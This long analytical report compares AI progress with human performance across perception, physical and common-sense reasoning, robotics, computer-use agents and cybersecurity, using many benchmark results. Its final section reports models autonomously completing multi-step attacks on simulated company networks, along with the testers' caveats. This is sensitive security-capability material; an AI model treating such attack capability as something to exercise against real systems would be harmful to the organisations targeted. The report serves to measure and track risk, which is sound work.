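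Tools changed the first four models' scores by −2 to +6 points and raised the last three models' scores by 18 to 23. The two sets of results may count attempts differently, so the gains are safer to compare than the scores themselves. Each point is also only one question. Still, the newer models seem much better at using tools to examine a picture. Developers can train this skill by reinforcement learning, though the scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from it.

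The same results also suggest that models miss details when they first look at an image, because cropping and measuring would not help them see better if they already had all the detail they needed. Some of the gain may instead come from using Python for calculations, since ZeroBench questions often take several steps. On Kimi's own test of elementary perception, which Kimi lists without tools, the best score in July was only 59.7%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

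Making models larger also helps, but not by much. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, the BabyVision score rose from 13.1% with 8 billion parameters to 22.2% with 235 billion, or about 6 points for each tenfold increase in size. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6%, slightly more than the version with 8 billion. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small model trained with general reinforcement learning, also scored low, at 15.1%.

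An experiment could settle whether models do poorly at visual tasks because their encoders lose detail or because they have had too little practice. Researchers would keep a model's encoder fixed, train the rest by reinforcement learning on millions of computer-drawn clocks and gauges, and then test the model on photographs of real ones, without tools. A score near the human level would mean that the encoder had kept the necessary detail and the model had lacked only practice. If the score stalled, the researchers could repeat the training while also training the encoder or letting the model crop images. A large improvement would then mean that checkable answers had been of limited use because the model had not received the detail it needed to find them.

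## Physical reasoning, common sense and robotics

A model may correctly identify what is in a scene but fail to predict what will happen next, and a robot also has to act on that prediction. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

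Moravec used evolution to explain why physical skills that feel easy to people are hard for machines. Animals have been adapting to the physical world for perhaps a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Walking across a room feels easy only because people don't notice the work their brains are doing. If he is right, physical skills are inherently hard, and we should expect AI to learn them slowly.

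Another explanation is a shortage of data. People rarely write down what bodies and objects do, because readers already know. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this reporting bias. It makes how often something appears in text a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, a crime novel describes one murder in detail but leaves out the millions of breaths its characters take.

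The two explanations overlap, since evolution gave people something like a long period of training before birth. But they lead to different predictions. If only data is missing, scores should rise quickly wherever developers supply it.

### Common sense in text

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes trick questions. In one public example, someone keeps adding ice cubes to a hot frying pan, and the model has to work out that no whole cubes are left at the end. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

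OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, had the highest of the first 13 scores on SimpleBench, at 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 81.9%, passing Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The newest figure, 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, which copied the leaderboard in September and could not recheck it later.

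The 83.7% human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five points either way, before allowing for differences between people. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore about level with the human sample, not clearly ahead of it.

Both reasoning training and model size seem to have helped on SimpleBench. DeepSeek's R1 scored 30.9%, compared with 18.9% for V3, which has the same number of parameters. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 34.5%, compared with 22.8% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. The benchmark's creators suggest that GPT-4o scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo (17.8% against 25.1%), because OpenAI had optimised the newer model for mathematics and coding, though they did not test this.

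### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a much simpler question became famous. A Mastodon user called Kevin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said he should walk, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

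In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Only five models were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time. Of 10,000 people given the same question with two buttons to choose from, 71.5% correctly chose "drive". The question is evidently harder than it looks, but most models still did much worse than people.

Experiments suggest that the models weighed the need for the car against the short distance, rather than lacking a fact that nobody bothers to write down. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop. A model's preference for walking should fall as the coffee shop gets farther away, but distance shouldn't matter for the car wash. In all seven models tested, however, the preference for walking followed the same curve for both, except that the car wash curve was shifted towards driving by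 a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven still said to walk to the car wash at 100 metres, and hiding the distance moved every model towards driving.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 similar questions, including some about plans to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. When models had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, they could often state the relevant fact once the researchers removed the original task. Instructions in the prompt also closed much of the gap without retraining. A lack of training data therefore doesn't explain failures in this kind of common sense, because the models had the knowledge but did not use it.

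Reasoning before answering often helps. In May 2026, chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* retested the question with a distance of 100 feet. GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 all failed with reasoning switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on. The question was widely known by then, so some newer models may simply have learned the answer.

### Predicting what objects will do

Spatial tests add pictures or video. VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about first-person videos of indoor scenes, according to *ViSRA* (2026). Some questions require a number, such as the size of a room, and close estimates earn partial credit. Others are multiple choice, such as which route leads to the sofa. When the benchmark appeared in December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score, 45.4%. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.7%. In September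 2026, *SpatialSpeak* reported 73.0% for a small model trained specifically on spatial tasks. People average 79.2%, according to Wizwand's *Human Level* page.

The averages hide large differences between question types. All scores below are percentages.

| Question type | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SpatialSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 94.3 | 48.2 | 73.8 |
| Distance between objects | 47.0 | 35.6 | 60.7 |
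| Object size | 60.4 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Room size | 45.9 | 51.7 | 79.9 |
| Which object is closest | 94.7 | 58.9 | 70.7 |
| Direction | 95.8 | 42.4 | 88.0 |
| Planning a route | 95.8 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Order of appearance | 100.0 | 66.7 | 86.9 |

SpatialSpeak scores higher than people on every type of measurement task but lower on all the other tasks. Route planning is by far its weakest area, at half the human score. A single comparison with "human level" would hide these differences between tasks.

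VSI-Bench also partly supports the data argument. The same SpatialSpeak model scored 63.3% with a smaller training set, so more spatial data added nearly ten points without making the model larger. Part of that gain may come from practice for the test, because one of the added collections targets the same kinds of question. Better use of an existing model can also raise scores. A method in *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) raised a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to 61.4% with no further training.

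The Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) consists of 100 drawings of a ball above some ramps, and the model must predict which of three buckets the ball will land in. Three volunteers answered every question correctly, according to Epoch AI's *VPCT* page. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 66% in August 2025, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

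Claude Opus 4.1, released two days before GPT-5, still scored 33% in Epoch AI's data, which is chance level. Yet Claude was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on SimpleBench, so a general rise in ability would not explain why only Claude scored at chance here. Either OpenAI had worked on something that Anthropic had not, or GPT-5 had become better at reading the drawings.

IntPhys 2 tests physical expectations more directly. Its simulated videos show objects behaving either normally or impossibly, for example by vanishing behind a screen or passing through something solid, and the model has to tell which events are possible (Meta FAIR, *Leaderboard*). Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) reported in *IntPhys 2* that most models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

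Newer tests give conflicting results on how far models trail people. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcome of an imagined change. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.4% in November 2026, against 77.2% for people. A month earlier, the same model had scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, against 93.1% for people, according to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). That test has 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. Its creators attributed 94% of the errors to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic, and longer reasoning did not help.

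FlowBench also tested the effect of training data on three open models that started close to chance. After training on simulated scenes, they scored about 76% on new simulated scenes, which was 26 to 32 points higher than before and 12 points higher than people. On real scenes, they still did worse than people and leading general models. The right data can therefore produce rapid progress on a physical reasoning task, but what a model learns in simulation transfers only partly to real scenes.

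### Robots in simulation and in the home

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced 100 simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. A program can produce as many demonstrations of these tasks as researchers want. On the 18 tasks researchers usually use to compare systems, PerAct (2022) succeeded about half of the time. *SAM2Act* (Fang, Grotz and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 86.8%.

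The table shows how quickly scores have risen on these tests. The SimpleBench gain allows for guessing.

| Test | People | First score | Newest score | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% (September 2024) | 86.6% (September 2026) | 0.10 |
| VSI-Bench | 79.2% | 45.4% (December 2024) | 73.0% (September 2026) | 0.06 |
| VPCT | 100% | 33% (October 2024) | 66% (August 2025) | Started at guessing |
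| IntPhys 2 | Nearly 100% | About 50% (June 2025) | – | – |
| RLBench, 18 tasks | – | About 50% (2022) | 86.8% (early 2025) | 0.07 |

These rates are lower than the 0.15 to 0.47 a month for the recent coding and mathematics benchmarks. Differences in slope could explain part of the gap, and VSI-Bench's partial credit makes its figure especially rough. But nothing in the table suggests that AI has made no progress in these domains.

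Household work is much further behind. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that robots have a success rate of 12% on household tasks and struggle in unstructured environments. It calls self-driving cars a notable exception. The 12% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show how fast performance is changing.

Much of the gap between 86.8% and 12% could come from the length of the tasks rather than the move out of simulation. If a chore has 15 steps, a robot completes each with a probability of 86.8%, and any failure ruins the chore, the robot will finish the whole chore 0.868¹⁵, or 12%, of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real robots can sometimes recover from a mistake and homes are more varied than RLBench, but it shows how a robot that handles single movements fairly well can still fail at most chores.

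Long chores are hard for robots even in simulation. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 simulated household tasks that required moving between rooms and using both hands. The winning system scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

### Why robots get so little practice

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and physical attempts are slow. If a chore takes ten minutes and putting everything back takes five more, one robot can make four attempts an hour. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training used about 1.6 million attempts, which would take one robot more than 45 years, working day and night. A thousand robots could make as many in about 17 days, but somebody would have to buy them, reset their rooms and repair them when grippers wear out or motors fail.

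Scoring is also harder on physical robots. A simulator records the position of every object, so a short program can check whether all the plates are in the cupboard. In a real kitchen, a person or another AI model has to judge from camera pictures whether the counter is clean and whether anything broke.

Simulation avoids these costs but introduces its own errors. Simulators only approximate friction, cloth and liquids, and a robot may learn a movement that works only because of the approximation. Developers reduce the problem by randomly varying weights, friction and lighting during training, so the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions.

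Training in simulation has worked well for walking. Joonho Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot's controller entirely in simulation, and the robot then crossed real mud, snow and rubble. Walking should be hard according to Moravec's evolutionary argument, but it is easy to practise because a simulator can reset a fallen robot instantly and measure how far it got. Handling household objects is harder to simulate because every cup, sleeve and cable behaves differently when touched.

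### How much would more data help?

Robotics models have far less training data than language models. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person some 750 million hours to read. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist said it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, one of the largest such collections announced by then. That is almost 3,000 times fewer hours, though an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of handling, and much of either dataset may be repetitive.

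Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, tested the effect of more varied training data in *π0.5* (2025). The system is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers trained versions on data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in homes that were new to the robot. Performance improved with the number of locations, and with about 100, the model did nearly as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes.

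Only about 400 hours of the model's training data showed mobile robots doing household tasks. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and pictures from the web. So the model could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen without a vast number of recorded chores, as long as it had related data to draw on.

This is good evidence that robots struggle in unfamiliar homes largely because they lack training data, but weaker evidence that the same is true of long chores. The winning BEHAVIOR system was built on π0.5, and the organisers had supplied 10,000 demonstrations, yet it completed only a small part of the work. More data might still fix this, but results so far do not show how much it would take.

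### Do the tests exaggerate the lag?

Many common-sense tests include only questions that models were already known to get wrong. SimpleBench was meant to have questions that were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Wu and colleagues rewrote questions that a strong model solved and kept those it failed. They say their benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, although it reports significant progress on the existing questions over six months.

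This kind of selection exaggerates how far models lag at first and can also exaggerate how quickly they catch up. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly, and researchers build a benchmark from the 500 it missed. That model scores zero on the benchmark. If the next model is no better overall but misses a different 500, it will score far above zero. This effect probably explains part of SimpleBench's steep rise.

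The objection has much less force against the household results, because household chores existed long before robots and weren't chosen because robots fail at them. BEHAVIOR's creators used a survey of what people wanted robots to do for them to help choose its activities. The success rate still depends on which chores a test includes and how strictly it grades them. But most adults can do nearly all of these chores, so even a set of tasks that favored robots would leave a wide gap between robots and people.

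## Web, computer use and long tasks

AI also lagged badly at computer use in early 2025, but models have probably since overtaken people on short desktop tasks. When OSWorld was released in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* presented a corrected version in July 2025. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI gives a frontier score of 66.3%, compared with about 72% for people. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the corrected version and one specialised agent system at 90.2%. The comparison with people is uncertain because the human score comes from the original tasks, and the corrections may have made them easier for people too.

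Even so, the catch-up took longer than Epoch AI expected. In 2025, when the best score was 42.5%, it predicted more than 85% by the end of that year. Models reached that level around the middle of 2026.

An OSWorld task starts from a saved copy of a desktop with certain files and programs open. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, the agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions until it finishes or runs out of steps. A script then checks the machine's final state to determine whether the task succeeded. A script could therefore check OSWorld results from the beginning, two years before models came close to saturating the benchmark.

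WebArena tests similar skills on copies of websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. When Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, the best agent completed 14.4% of the tasks and people completed 78.2%. OpenAI reported 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025.

BrowseComp tests persistent searching more than clicking. Its questions have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. AI was ahead of people on it almost from the start. In April 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research answered 51.5% of the questions, while people who had two hours per question answered about 29%. Dividing the search among several agents raises scores. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 88.0% for one model working alone and 93.3% for the same model in a multi-agent set-up.

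| Benchmark | Period | Scores | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 to January 2025 | 14.4% → 58.1% | 0.12 |
| OSWorld, then OSWorld-Verified | April 2024 to August 2026 | 12% → 86.0% | 0.14 |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 to September 2026 | 51.5% → 91.5% | 0.14 |

These rates are close to the 0.15 a month for SWE-bench Verified, though the benchmarks' slopes may differ and the harnesses changed. Progress in computer use seems to have started later than in coding but to have been about as fast.

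### Two scores for OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) replaces them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and look up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent may have to ask a simulated user about a discrepancy.

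Each task has about 27 checkpoints. As Epoch AI explains, the full (or binary) completion score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passed 19 of 20 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 95% and a full-completion score of zero. An agent that finished one task in five and passed no checkpoints on the others would score 20% on both.

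Claude Opus 4.8 had the best full-completion score in June 2026, at 20.6%. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's partial score was already 54.8%, so most of the 52-point gap between 20.6% and 72.6% comes from switching measures.

The remaining 18 points also come from results that aren't directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on all 108 tasks in the June release, while OpenAI used only the tasks in an August release that work without internet access. Steel, which tracks published results, warns that the August release changed both tasks and grading.

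The most recent like-for-like gain at the frontier in partial scores comes from OpenAI's own tests. On the same offline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, a gain of 0.32 in log-odds. Astra also took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulation, down from 75. Two later models in Steel's list, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored slightly lower than Astra on the offline tasks.

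Full completion has also improved, but by an uncertain amount. In November, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.3% and Claude Opus 5 at 31.4%, both with a 500-step limit. It also lists a second Opus 5 run at 44.3% with the same effort setting, but does not identify the task release for either Opus 5 run. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 after modifying some of the tasks and the grading. The best agents therefore complete roughly 30% to 45% of tasks.

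### Clicking, waiting and unscored steps

Early agents often chose the right button but missed it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this problem in AppAgent, a system for operating smartphones, where small errors in position could make a correct choice fail. Visual perception was therefore one of the limits on computer use.

That limit has loosened considerably. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% without tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%. Errors fell by about two-thirds, a gain of 1.34 in log-odds. Between the same two models, the gain on OSWorld 2.0 was about a quarter as large. The benchmarks' slopes differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but a smaller gain on OSWorld 2.0 is what we would expect if missed clicks were no longer the main reason for failure on long tasks.

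Agents can also use code instead of clicking. To change 200 cells in a spreadsheet, for example, an agent can write a short program that edits the file. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and direct connections to other software, while Claude Opus 4.7 split most of its activity evenly between these methods and the visible interface. Coding ability can therefore raise computer-use scores, but it can't explain all of the catch-up, because Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in a category that excludes coding actions.

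Practice is slow because software needs time to respond. Yuan and colleagues inserted a three-second pause after every action, or 16 minutes over the 318 actions Opus 4.7 averaged per task. At 40 minutes per attempt, one virtual machine would take about 122 years to run 1.6 million attempts, the number in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training. Ten thousand virtual machines could finish in four and a half days, and a program can reset each one by loading a saved copy. Developers would still have to pay to run the model. At customer prices, one attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or $579 for a group of eight.

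Scoring only the final state makes each of these attempts less useful for training, because an agent that completes 299 steps correctly and then enters the wrong date gets the same score as one that never opened the form. Partial credit would help, but someone has to write the checkpoints and close loopholes in them. In one of the benchmark's own examples, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a check that looks only at the places along the way would also accept a driving route.

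### How small errors compound

As with a robot doing chores, an agent's chance of completing all *n* steps of a task, with probability *p* at each and no recovery from mistakes, is

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.5% cuts the error rate by three-quarters and more than doubles the completion rate, to 78%. This helps explain why scores on long tasks can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

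With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks and took 318 steps on average. By the formula, that implies 99.4% reliability per step. Over the 30 steps of a typical task on the original OSWorld, the same reliability gives a success rate of 83%. Yuan and colleagues put frontier agents at 79% to 83% on that benchmark. An agent with the same reliability per step on both benchmarks could therefore score 83% on the original and 14% on OSWorld 2.0.

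The match is less convincing when the tasks are grouped by length. If the number of steps rises in proportion to human time, a 45-minute task takes about 150 steps, and the formula predicts a 40% success rate, with higher rates for shorter tasks. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and on none longer than 163 minutes, so something besides length makes the new tasks hard.

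Success on long tasks also depends on how often an agent recovers from its mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of those errors, its effective error rate is 1%, which raises its chance of finishing 50 steps without an unrepaired error from 36% to 61%. But the agents that Yuan and colleagues studied spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes.

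### Customer service, freelance work and a board game

Results on other long tasks have been quite different. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced tau-bench in 2024 to test agents that serve customers of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and changes records through software tools. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Given eight attempts at each retail task, it succeeded every time on less than 25% of them. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass all eight only 43% of the time.

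In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telephone-company tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Two months earlier, no model had passed 49%. Agents in tau-bench work through text and tools without reading a screen, and the final records give developers an exact result to train on. But this is one developer's figure for one kind of customer service, so it doesn't show that agents can handle customers in general.

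Freelance work was much harder at first. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent could complete only 2.5% of a collection of real projects. A project counts as completed if people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder, the collection has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

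The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. This was an increase from about 6 projects to 38, or roughly 0.22 a month in log-odds, faster than on OSWorld. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the models may account for only part of the gain. Still, Fable 5's rate was almost twice the 8.3% that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in the same update.

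EBR-bench tests whether a model can learn during the test. The model plays *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. It plays repeatedly, keeps notes, and is told that only its last few games count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that three leading models did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. They kept using similar decks of cards and took avoidable damage. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only two to three and a half objectives to their scores.

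Some of this failure came from the harness software, which compresses a model's working memory into a summary when it fills up. Compressing sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page.

Newer models then overturned the July result. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to test learning in general rather than the discovery of one trick. Epoch AI says frontier models have averaged above the median human since Astra's release, but the human sample is small, as only 13 people finished.

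Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one EBR-bench set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, the difference had been close to zero or negative, but that result is now outdated as evidence that AI can't learn on the job.

### Training for the job

OSWorld scores rose most sharply once developers began to train models for computer use. In January 2025, OpenAI announced its Computer-Using Agent, which scored 38.1%, while the previous best published score was about 22%. OpenAI trained the agent with reinforcement learning on top of GPT-4o's vision and sold it as part of a product that operates websites. Developers then bought large numbers of copies of websites and office software. OpenAI attributes Astra's performance on office work partly to targeted training for professional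 environments.

This sequence is consistent with both checkability and investment as causes. Developers could have used OSWorld's script to reward successful attempts in 2024, so checkable answers were not enough until developers used such checks at scale. But investment would have achieved less without software that resets easily and leaves a final state that a program can inspect. Household robots also attract investment, but they remain much further behind.

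The recipe also seems easy to copy. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, raised its full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 4.6% with M3 to 26.9% with M3.1 Flash in less than six months. The M3.1 Flash run allowed several actions per step, but that option had added only about two points for Opus 4.8. Such a large, quick gain looks more like targeted training than a general advance, although differences between task releases may have contributed.

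EBR-bench, by contrast, offers some evidence of general improvement. It uses an obscure board game, which is close to the unusual kind of task that Burnham wanted as a test of general ability. In July, Epoch AI took the models' failure to improve as evidence that AI was still fairly limited by its training. The rapid gains that followed suggest that longer practice on other tasks had improved planning and note-taking in general, though outsiders can't rule out that developers trained on games. Models have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a better-known card game, where they now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest.

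The Remote Labor Index is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the checkability view, because people have to judge the work. The simplest explanation is that skills such as handling files and finishing many steps in order were learned on checkable tasks and carried over to work without automatic checks. But the absolute rate is low, so the first 38 projects may instead have been the ones most like tasks that developers already knew how to grade.

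### What remains slow

Computer use has caught up with software on short tasks, but it is much less clear that it has caught up in the length of task an agent can finish. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks under 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon on computer use is probably shorter than 45 minutes. METR put the software horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, which is at least 16 times as long. Even the low end of METR's confidence interval, five hours, is about 7 times as long. OSWorld 2.0 may simply be stricter than METR's tasks, and these are not the newest models, but the comparison does not suggest that the 40-to-100-fold gap of early 2025 has disappeared.

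Agents do worst when they have to work out and keep track of facts that aren't in the instructions. In the expense claim, for example, an agent may find the right receipt and make every click correctly, but still get the claim wrong because it misses the email that changes it or guesses how to resolve a discrepancy instead of asking. More computing power helps only to a limited extent. GPT-5.5 got a partial score of 49.5% with about 37,000 tokens per task, and Opus 4.8 used six times as many to reach 54.8%.

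Developers could train agents to notice such changes by building more environments in which information arrives late or contradicts an earlier document. These environments are harder to make than a copy of a booking site because someone has to keep every date, amount and message consistent and decide which responses are acceptable. Experts who build financial models in spreadsheets face similar demands. In Snorkel AI's November listing, the best agent completed 15.8% of the 101 spreadsheet modeling tasks in MBABench 2.0. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed half as many in ChatGPT as in OpenAI's Codex harness.

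## Cybersecurity and the life sciences

Progress in these two domains matters for safety as well as for business, because AI that is skilled in them could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a dangerous biological virus. Work in both domains requires specialist knowledge and involves long practical tasks. But a program can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system has worked, while a laboratory experiment can take weeks and needs trained people to carry it out.

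### Doubling times in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests leading models, often before their release. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how AISI estimates time horizons, using much the same method as METR. Each task asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained test system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that older and newer models work under the same conditions.

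| Date of estimate | Doubling time of the 80% horizon | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The later jump is much harder to measure. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

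Until February, AI was improving about as fast in cybersecurity as in software generally. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks, both at 80% success. Given the small number of models behind each figure, the two are practically the same.

### Simulated networks

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack on its first network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders,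 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI did not conclude that the model could attack well-defended systems.

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

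The test was still easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that nobody was defending the network, the software lacked the newest security updates, and a set-up error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

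Zero Energy is also a poor measure of how fast models are improving. It is a single task with one pass mark, so the success rate went from zero to 100% between two models released a few months apart, and would have done so whether the second model was slightly or vastly better. Time and cost are better measures of progress after that point. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

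### Was Mythos Preview ahead of general progress?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI's domain indices can detect a one-off jump like this one, but they can't show how fast a domain improves over the long term.

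The comparison is with earlier cybersecurity results, so it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in other domains. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi relays a claim by Naam that it wasn't. Naam found that on Epoch AI's general index, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for all developers, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. If he is right, the jump in cybersecurity was larger than the jump in general ability. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that Naam's analysis is meaningful, and Epoch AI's own interval includes a lead as short as three months.

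The two main skills in the domain are exploiting known flaws and finding new ones. Most of the benchmarks in the index test the first, and Epoch AI considers the improvement there clear. It is less sure about the second, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill in source code. It looked instead at the serious flaws that 21 organisations had published, and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had just offered companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding.

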